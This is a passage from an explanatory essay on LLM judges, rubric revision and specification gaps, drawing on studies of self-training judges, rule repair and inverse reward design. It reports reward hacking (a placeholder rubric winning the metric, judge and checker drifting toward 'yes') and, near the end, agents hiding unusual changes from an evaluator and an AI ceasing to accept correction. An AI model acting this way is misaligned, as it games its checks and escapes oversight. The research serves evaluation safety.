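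Automatic rubric selection can fail more severely. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge's output no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 for every quality. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, because the human scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's generous ratings. The software therefore selected the placeholder rubric as the best, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

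### Criteria that change during grading

So far the intent has stayed fixed while the judge changed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people also revise what they want as they grade. It studied nine practitioners using a tool that builds judges from its users' grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but seeing the outputs led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The paper calls this *criteria drift*.

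Drift can make a judge wrong even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge agrees with a developer on all 200 test cases, and the developer then changes the verdict on ten of them. The judge now has an error rate of 5%. In the model, this error is part of δ, and neither a better reader nor a clearer rubric would have prevented it.

Some drift brings the criteria closer to the intent. The developer in the shipping example might see an agent "correct" the contract price and realise that the rubric needs an exception for special prices. The developer wanted the contract price kept all along but had not thought to say so. In other cases, such as Hart's electric toy car, the author makes a choice only after seeing the case.

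But people can also get used to poor work. A grader who has read hundreds of padded answers may start to accept padding, and so agree more often with a lenient judge. A developer can't tell from the new verdicts alone which kind of drift has occurred, but has a better chance if the reason for each change is recorded. The developer should also regrade the early cases so that the judge does not learn from two different standards.

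### Revisions that helped

Rewriting a rubric can work well when each revision responds to a confirmed failure. In the RubricArmor method, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a model attacks a rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. After a quality judge confirms the defect, the system revises the rubric. It accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

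The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known better answer. They counted how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score, with half credit for ties:

| How the rubric was revised | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No revision | 70.1% |
| A model suggested possible defects but wrote no answer | 71.7% |
| A model wrote an answer without a deliberate or confirmed defect | 72.8% |
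| Full method | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little, and on one set of difficult conversations it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. If the model fixes defects the rubric doesn't have, the revised rubric can penalise good answers. The full method did more than add rules, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

This is good evidence that revision can narrow the gap, because the revisions did not use the labels on the pairs. The rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons when the researchers used them to train other models.

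The gains levelled off after the early rounds. Yang and colleagues see this as convergence, because fewer attacks succeed against a better rubric. The plateau could also mean that the system had run out of defects it could recognise. One model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, and the finished rubrics still lost credit on about 23% of the pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can enter the rubric.

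Even a good rubric can become less useful as the model it trains improves. Once every answer meets the criteria, the scores no longer show which answer is better. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this with a model that writes a new rubric for each group of answers. After one round of training, the researchers continued with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the trained model's latest answers. The updated writer produced larger gains on all four tests of open-ended writing. Training the rubric writer further on the original model's answers could make it worse.

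The rubric writer earns part of its reward for criteria that separate the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is

v(1 − v)

This is highest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. Swapping every pass and fail leaves it unchanged, so a criterion that rewards padding can score as high as one that penalises it. To distinguish between them, the researchers also reward the writer for putting a set of ranked answers in the right order.

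Average accuracy on six tests of judging was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers, and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The ranked answers added only 1.2 points, probably because a language model asked for criteria already tends to describe good answers rather than bad ones. But the separation reward alone would not correct a rubric writer whose criteria favored worse answers. *AMARIS* (2026), which also revises rubrics during training, guards against drift by keeping a core set of criteria that no revision can change.

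### Judges that train themselves

A developer can also leave the rubric alone and retrain the judge on its own verdicts. In Meta-Rewarding, the 2024 method described earlier, biases in the meta-judge were preventing further gains by the third round. Newer methods have kept improving for more rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text over four rounds, with an average gain of about 10% in the first and about 3% in each later one. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model it evaluates, and the model was still improving after ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked after two. Some of the judge's training examples include answers better than the model could write in a single attempt, and leaving these out reduced the gains.

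*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such training can succeed and then go wrong. The judge applies a rubric and explains its verdicts. A copy of the judge, called the checker, scores each explanation from 0 to 4, and this score is the judge's only reward. After every training step, the researchers update the checker to match the judge.

In an earlier design, the checker answered yes or no to a list of questions, in the same format as the judge's verdicts. Training then made both more likely to say yes. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while the judge's accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%. Switching to the separate score from 0 to 4 made the reward a much better guide to accuracy. The reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%.

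Even with this repair, training helped only up to a point. The table follows a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, similar to the training data | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full rubrics, similar to the training data | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better answer | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
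| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Between steps 130 and 200, the judge improved on the difficult criteria and got worse on everything else, ending below its starting point on three tests. A developer who watched only the top row would have seen improvement and kept training.

To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with verdicts that people had verified. They combined the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error c, measured as a share of the full scale:

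V = (A + 2(1 − c)) / 3

The checker's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and the errors in both can add up. V peaked near step 130, when the checker began to get worse. The estimate at the peak was 0.742 (95% interval 0.685 to 0.797), so a set of this size can identify the best step only roughly. The other tests weren't used to choose that step, which makes their agreement more convincing.

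A model with 27 billion parameters declined much less and kept improving at choosing the better answer. Its size may not be the reason, because the researchers also penalised it for moving too far from the original model. In the 9-billion-parameter experiments, updating the checker clearly worked better than leaving it unchanged. Training with a larger outside checker gave better results than training with the updated one on summaries and on choosing answers, but it lowered the judge's accuracy on medical conversations to about 80%, below where it had started.

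In terms of the model, λ and δ were favourable for the first 130 steps and unfavourable afterwards. The training reward did not show the change, because it came from the checker that was getting worse.

### Repairing rules while preserving their intent

Revising one rule can also change how a judge reads the others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with 57 short rules adapted from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Six judges checked AI answers against all the rules together and against each rule separately. In one case, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the judges, found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

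The verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts on each rule in roughly 10% to 30% of cases when the set had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Nearly all the significant shifts on individual rules were towards leniency. A developer who adds a rule may therefore change verdicts on rules that nobody edited. These results don't show which verdict was right, since other rules can properly affect how a reader understands a rule.

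RuleForge, the researchers' method for repairing rules, builds on the procedure for refining rules from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. One model looks for cases on which different readings of the rules disagree, and another rewrites the rules to reduce the disagreement. On its own, this would favour any clear rule, including a clear rule that the author would hate. The method therefore looks for the set of rules with the lowest value of

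worst-case ambiguity + w × intent penalty

where w is the weight on preserving the intent. A language model sets the penalty by comparing each revised rule with the original and scoring it from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that the revision only clarifies what was already there. The scoring instructions allow this score for new rules that rank the existing ones in a reasonable order.

This remedy repeats the regress, because the model that protects the intent is another judge with another rubric, and it is given the original rules instead of the author's intent, I. It can at best measure how far the revised specification, S′, departs from the original, S, but the author wants to know how far S′ departs from I.

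Liao and colleagues ran the method ten times and kept the two sets of rules with the highest training rewards. Both sets received an intent penalty of 0, but their first new rules set opposite priorities. One puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules when they conflict, while the other puts the safety and legal rules ahead of everything else. If a user explicitly asked for help with a crime, the two sets would lead to opposite verdicts.

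OpenAI's own document ranks its rules, and users cannot override the highest-ranked ones, which include the rules against giving dangerous information and helping with illicit behaviour. The revision that puts users first therefore reverses part of what OpenAI wrote. The model that set the penalty did not have this ranking, because the researchers had removed it before they began. They consider both revisions valid interpretations of the unranked rules, which is defensible.

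The measured improvement doesn't show which revision is better, because it compares the judge's verdicts only with each other. In a test on 500 new cases, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent in 17.8% of all cases with one revised set and 21.4% with the other, and from consistent to inconsistent in only about 4%. Retraining the judge for consistency has the same limitation. It cut one model's inconsistency from 71% to 38%, but the researchers note that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set. A smaller model also became more consistent, but it then found a violation in almost every case.

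For most of the rules, the weakness of the intent score probably matters little. Many revisions only spell out a vague phrase, and the penalty should discourage absurd or needlessly specific changes. The weakness matters most where the original doesn't address a serious conflict, because two reasonable ways of filling the gap can have very different consequences. Wahi's system provides another reason not to rely on a model's reading of a revision. A model there approved six changes to AI instructions that made results worse when the software tested them, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

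The conflicting revisions also show how the method helps, by putting the judge's priorities in writing. Before the repair, a judge had to balance users' wishes against safety case by case, and nobody could easily see how it did so. Afterwards, one sentence at the top of the list stated which came first. An author who read both versions would see the difference at once and could choose between them. Liao and colleagues say that people should check every set of rules the method produces and that the designers should choose the ranking.

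RuleForge also compares every revision with the original rules instead of the previous version, so a series of small changes cannot move far from the original without affecting the score. A developer who accepted a revised set without reading it and started another run from it would lose this protection. A ranking the author never chose would then be part of the "original intent", and the model would penalise any attempt to correct it.

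## Where the regress can stop

If nobody reads a revised rubric, a priority that a model chose can become part of the official intent. Judges that check and correct one another therefore need an *anchor*, a source of verdicts that doesn't depend on any of them. The obvious anchor is the rule's author, but a set of concrete cases with known answers could also serve. A different proposal is for the judge to treat its rubric as evidence of the intent and consult the author when that evidence doesn't settle a case.

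### Final verdicts and infallible ones

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), the US Supreme Court considered when federal courts should re-examine state court convictions. Justice Robert Jackson doubted that a reversal by a higher court proved that justice had been better done. He wrote that the justices were "infallible only because we are final", and that a court above them, if one existed, would reverse a good share of their own reversals.

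A verdict is *final* if nobody has the authority to overrule it, and *infallible* if it cannot be wrong. The developer in the shipping example has the final word on what the program is for. If the developer has two conflicting aims and has never chosen between them, their verdict also makes the intent definite, as the officials' decision does in Hart's example of the electric toy car.

But even someone whose intent is already settled can misjudge a case. A busy developer might try the three parcels in the tests, see the right prices and approve the hard-coded program, then withdraw the approval after trying a fourth parcel. The approval was final until the developer withdrew it, but it did not match the developer's own intent. Such lapses can be frequent. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a clearly dangerous command. People also revise their criteria as they grade.

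One part of the regress ends with the developer, whose considered verdict about their own wishes doesn't need approval from a higher authority. A meta-judge's verdict about those wishes does need support from elsewhere, because the wishes belong to someone else. The developer can still make mistakes, and can reduce that risk by looking more carefully, but this takes time that the judge was meant to save.

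### How many human labels a judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a coding agent's programs are acceptable. The developer could label a random sample by hand, but a judge could label far more programs, with some mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much a judge can help if the developer uses the hand-labelled sample to correct it. A standard correction is

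estimate = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

H is the share of the sample that the developer accepts, J_sample is the share of it that the judge accepts, and J_all is the share of a much larger collection that the judge accepts. Suppose the developer accepts 92% of the sample, while the judge accepts 82% of it and 80% of the larger collection. The sample was probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be lower than 92%. With a weight λ of 0.5, it is 91%.

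The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the developer's. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the developer still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels needed without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the developer at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. In that case, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels by more than half.

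The table compares three imaginary judges of an agent that gets 900 out of 1,000 programs right. Each judge agrees with the developer on exactly 900 of the 1,000 programs.

| Judge | Good programs accepted (of 900) | Bad programs rejected (of 100) | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 855 | 45 | 824 |
| Catches every bad program but is too strict | 800 | 100 | 556 |

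All three judges have 90% agreement, but the first is useless and the third saves nearly half the work. The strict judge shows why the saving is limited. It is wrong about 100 programs and the agent fails on 100, so measuring the judge's error rate takes as many labels as measuring the agent's failure rate directly. Giving the judge half weight recovers part of the benefit.

The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct and binary, that the labelled cases are a random sample, and that the method uses only the labels and verdicts. Its condition on accuracy fits a developer who uses an older model to evaluate a new one on a task that is about as hard to judge as to perform. If judging is easier, the limit loosens. In one version of the result, a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to an eighth.

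In experiments with models from 2024, the possible saving exceeded one half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far smaller. The theorem places no condition on how the judge reaches its verdicts, so the same limit applies to a panel or a stack of meta-judges if its final verdicts are no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

To estimate a success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 860 random labels, or 430 with the best judge that the theorem allows. That number does not grow with the number of programs the agent writes, so a few hundred careful labels can support an estimate for millions of programs. However, they provide little information about rare cases, and the developer needs new labels when the agent changes, because a judge's bias can differ from one model to the next.

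Without any human labels, a judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models get the same 80 right, but one gets 5 more right and the other gets 15 more. If the developer uses the judge's answers as the key, the weaker model scores 95 and the better one 85, because the better model disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key strongly disturbed the ranking of ten leading models but did not fully reverse it.

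The labels also have to come from people. In Wahi's experiment, a model supplied most of the reference scores, and all the agents and judges came from one family of models. Higher agreement could therefore partly reflect a preference the models share.

### Raters who disagree for good reasons

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats disagreement among human raters as an obstacle to reproducible evaluation. That is reasonable when the raters are careless, but people can also disagree because a case has several defensible readings. Kohli noted that people disagree systematically over questions like those in the nine-judge experiment, but still had to count one answer to each question as correct to score the judges.

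Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what this practice hides. Most rating tasks force a person to choose one answer, even if the person considers two answers reasonable. Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic, and 30 choose "yes" and 70 choose "no". At least two situations could produce this result:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | People who accept "yes" |
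|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear disagreement | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| An unclear comment | 0 | 40 | 60, who split evenly when forced to choose | 60 |

A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the first comment and remove the second. The forced choices are identical for both comments, so the moderator cannot use them to tell the comments apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full set of reasonable answers is recoverable only if the instructions specify what raters should do when several answers seem right. For example, the task could include a "maybe" option for that situation.

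This affects which judge a developer chooses, because models also differ in how they answer when they consider both options reasonable. In a test of eight models on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small second to last. When the researchers compared full sets of reasonable answers instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and 11 tasks and finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the best alternative.

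The human data in this comparison were partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, using a range of rates they had measured in the models. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking can change drastically, but not how often it would with real raters. At low rates of overlap, the best of the ordinary measures did almost as well as the new one. The suggested repair needs little extra data, since asking for both kinds of answer on about 100 cases recovered most of the benefit.

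When raters disagree, an anchor's usefulness depends on whose intent the rule expresses. If the rule expresses one developer's intent, other people's ratings are only evidence of what that developer wants, and the developer can overrule the raters even if they all agree.

A public rule about toxic comments has no single author in this sense. An anchor can still identify verdicts that almost nobody considers reasonable, and a judge that gives those verdicts has made a mistake. In contested cases, the ratings show how opinion is divided, but someone with the authority has to decide whether "most people could call it toxic" is enough to remove a comment. Adding more raters would measure the division more precisely, but someone would still have to make that decision.

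### Checking a specification against cases

A developer can also check a judge against something that does not depend on anyone's reading of a description, such as concrete test cases. In *Verus-SpecGym*, test cases exposed the 49 faulty specifications, out of 191, that the judge had approved. The judge had seen only a few sample tests. The full set came from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and consisted of official tests and "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs.

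One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers were not both even. A reader might easily miss this mistake, since 2 is the most common shared factor and the two conditions usually agree. The pair 3 and 6 reveals it, because both numbers are divisible by 3 and the specification accepts them. In another problem, the program had to find the best rectangle it could make from a set of sticks, but the model's specification accepted any rectangle.

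Cases like these catch mistakes for two reasons. A reader who compares two general descriptions can overlook the same exception in both, whereas running a specification on a particular input shows one of its consequences. The hacks also came from people who were looking for problems, so these people did not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the specification. The commit-first repair for judges of mathematics similarly replaces an overall impression with a comparison of two definite answers.

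A developer who collects only examples of good work can accept faulty specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed on 77% of the problems when the researchers tested them only on valid inputs and correct outputs, which a specification should accept. Adding cases that a specification should reject reduced this to 58%, so about a quarter of the specifications that passed the first test were faulty.

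People often know the right verdict on a case without being able to state the rule behind it. Similarly, a model can solve problems it has failed to specify correctly. The researchers looked at 187 problems that had only one right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. When they asked the same model to solve these problems in Python, it succeeded on 153.

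### Why a set of cases is still incomplete

If examples are the whole specification, the hard-coded shipping program meets it, because it passes all three of its tests. When a set of tests leaves ten yes-or-no cases open, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules pass every test, and any two of them differ on at least one of the open cases.

A larger test set exposes more mistakes, but rare ones take many more tests to find. If a specification is wrong about one ordinary case in a hundred, 300 random tests will expose the mistake about 95% of the time. If it is wrong about one case in a million, 300 tests will miss it 99.97% of the time, and an agent under optimisation pressure might find that case and use it repeatedly. Deliberately difficult tests are better at finding rare mistakes, but passing them does not establish an error rate for ordinary use.

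*Verus-SpecGym* estimated how many of the known faults a smaller set of tests would have caught. For most kinds of test, a few dozen per problem caught nearly all of them, which is a good reason not to collect endless variations of the same case. But the estimate compared the smaller sets with the full set, so it could not count faults that the full set missed.

A case also doesn't include the reason behind it. In the shipping example, one test contained a price that was plainly wrong, and another contained a price the developer had chosen because of a contract. The two tests look alike because both prices contradict the price list. Forbidding changes to any test would protect the contract price but also preserve the mistake. To treat the tests differently, an evaluator has to consider why the developer might have written each one.

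### A rubric as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a formal way to do this. The paper studied robots that act on a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer tests it on maps with grass and dirt, without thinking about lava. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive into lava, because the formula gives lava an arbitrary score.

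Their method treats the formula as evidence of what the engineer wants, given the particular maps the engineer had in mind. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the engineer's choice is no evidence that lava is harmless. People interpret speech similarly. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

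The same reasoning can apply to a rubric. Let r be the rubric, t a possible intent, and M the cases the author had in mind. The method assumes that the author probably chose a rubric that works well in those cases:

P(r | t, M) ∝ exp(β V(r, t, M))

V(r, t, M) is how good the results of following r in M would be, judged by t. The number β expresses how well the author chooses. At β = 0 the author picks a rubric at random, and at high values the author almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each intent:

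P(t | r, M) ∝ P(r | t, M) P(t)

P(t) is the *prior*, the probability of the intent before the evaluator has seen the rubric.

Suppose the shipping developer writes the rubric "approve a change that makes a test match the price list" while thinking only of typing mistakes in ordinary prices. The developer could also have written the same rubric with an exception for special prices, or "reject every change to a test". The evaluator considers three possible intents with equal priors. V is 1 if a rubric handles typing mistakes as the intent requires and 0 otherwise, and β is 3.

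| What the developer might want | Prior | Chance of writing this rubric | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test should match the price list | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| Tests should match the list, except for special prices | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| Only the developer should change tests | 33% | 5% | 4% |

The rubric is strong evidence against the third intent, but it does not distinguish between the first two, because they agree about every case the developer had in mind.

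Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 10 and asking the developer a question carries a loss of 1. If an agent corrects an ordinary typo, approving the change has a 4% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 0.4, so the evaluator approves it. Another agent changes a test that names a particular customer, unlike any test in M. Approval would be wrong under the second and third intents, for an expected loss of 5.2, and rejection would be wrong under the first, for an expected loss of 4.8. Both exceed 1, so the evaluator asks the developer, who explains the contract.

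A judge that applied the rubric literally would have approved both changes. The evaluator in the example avoided this mistake without knowing about the contract, but it needed a sign that the case was unusual. If the test had not named the customer, the evaluator would have treated the price as ordinary and approved the change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world of grass, dirt, targets and lava. They combined it with cautious planning, so that the robot avoided outcomes whose value was uncertain. A robot that followed the designer's formula drove through the lava, while theirs went around it. Their robot could avoid the lava even in versions where the designer had given it no way to label lava. The results show that the method works in a small world with a precise list of possible goals, which is much simpler than interpreting a page of English.

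Later work made the evidence richer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers wrote a separate formula for each of several environments, and the method combined them. This took the designers less work and gave better results than writing a single formula for all the environments. Similarly, a developer could write short rubrics for several projects, including one that involves contracts. An evaluator could compare the rubrics and learn that special prices sometimes matter.

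### What the evaluator has to assume

The evaluator in the example needed a list of intents, a prior, the alternatives the developer might have written, a description of M and a value for β. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states similar requirements, including that the designer's options and the robot's planning method are known. Each of these is a specification that can be wrong.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observation cannot supply the missing assumptions. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and p is the *planner*, the way the person turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R.

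Even an observer who knew what the developer would do in every possible situation could not tell from that behaviour alone what the developer wanted. The developer might want working programs and pursue them sensibly, want broken programs and always choose the worst way to get them, or want nothing and act from habit. Watching the developer for longer cannot help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

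Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. A realistic account has to describe human biases in detail, so an account in which the person wants nothing can be simpler. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so an account in which the developer wants broken programs is about as simple as one in which the developer wants working ones. The simplicity of a description depends on the language it is written in, but they argue that any reasonable language gives this result.

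Inverse reward design depends on the assumption that β is positive, meaning that authors tend to write rubrics that serve their aims. If β were −3 in the shipping example, the same rubric would make it 84% likely that only the developer should change tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that β is positive, as anyone would, but nothing in the rubric shows it.

The regress can stop partly because people share assumptions about how behaviour reflects intent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A language model may have acquired many of them from human writing, along with the practice that Wittgenstein thought a rule-follower needs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot justify these assumptions, but it leaves open whether a model trained on human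 writing has them and whether its versions are accurate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a further objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to consult them, because their answers are informative. It loses that reason once it expects to learn nothing more from them. If its prior or its way of interpreting people's answers was wrong, it can end up confident in the wrong goal, and it will then have no reason to let people correct it. For the AI's uncertainty to protect people, designers must therefore specify that uncertainty correctly too.

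Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with powerful agents that might resist being switched off, but a less powerful judge can fail in the same way. Suppose the evaluator in the shipping example had never considered an exception for special prices. It would then give the first intent a probability of 92%, calculate an expected loss of 0.85 for approving the change to the contract price, and approve it without asking. If the developer objected afterwards, the evaluator could explain the objection only by giving more probability to the third intent. It would then have drawn the wrong conclusion from a truthful objection, and would start to reject useful corrections.

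### Whether a wrong assumption does less harm

Defenders of the approach can accept that it moves the specification gap, and reply that the gap may do less harm in its new place. A mistake about how people express their intentions often makes an evaluator too cautious or not cautious enough in general, whereas a mistake in a rubric produces a definite wrong verdict. In the shipping example, the value of β turns out to matter little for the case that the developer did not foresee:

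| Assumed β | Probability that only the developer should change tests | Ordinary typing mistake | Test that names a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Asks | Asks |
| 3 | 4% | Approves | Asks |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | Approves | Asks |
| Rubric applied literally | | Approves | Approves (wrong) |

An evaluator that greatly underestimates the developer's skill asks an unnecessary question about a typing mistake. An evaluator that greatly overestimates that skill still asks about the customer, because the two leading intents fit the rubric equally well at every value of β. Unnecessary questions are easy to notice, and each answer gives the developer another verdict to use as an anchor. If a literal judge approves the wrong price, the developer gets no warning until a customer complains.

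Another advantage of assumptions about authors in general is that developers can test them on many rubrics at once, whereas an exception written into one rubric helps only with that rubric. If authors usually forget special customers, deleted files or unusual currencies, an evaluator can learn to ask about them even when a new rubric does not mention them.

The reply is weaker when the assumptions leave out the correct intent. In that case the evaluator approved the contract change, as the literal judge did, and became worse at ordinary corrections after the developer objected. Letting an evaluator interpret a rubric's purpose can also do harm when the author meant the rubric strictly. An evaluator that considers many possible reasons for a ban on deleting customer records might find one that seems to permit a deletion, unless the penalty for a wrong approval is high enough to make it ask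 first.

Optimisation pressure also threatens the approach. The evaluator asks only when a case looks different from those the author had in mind, so training could favour agents that make unusual changes look routine. For example, the agent could have avoided the question by removing the customer's name from the test before correcting the price.
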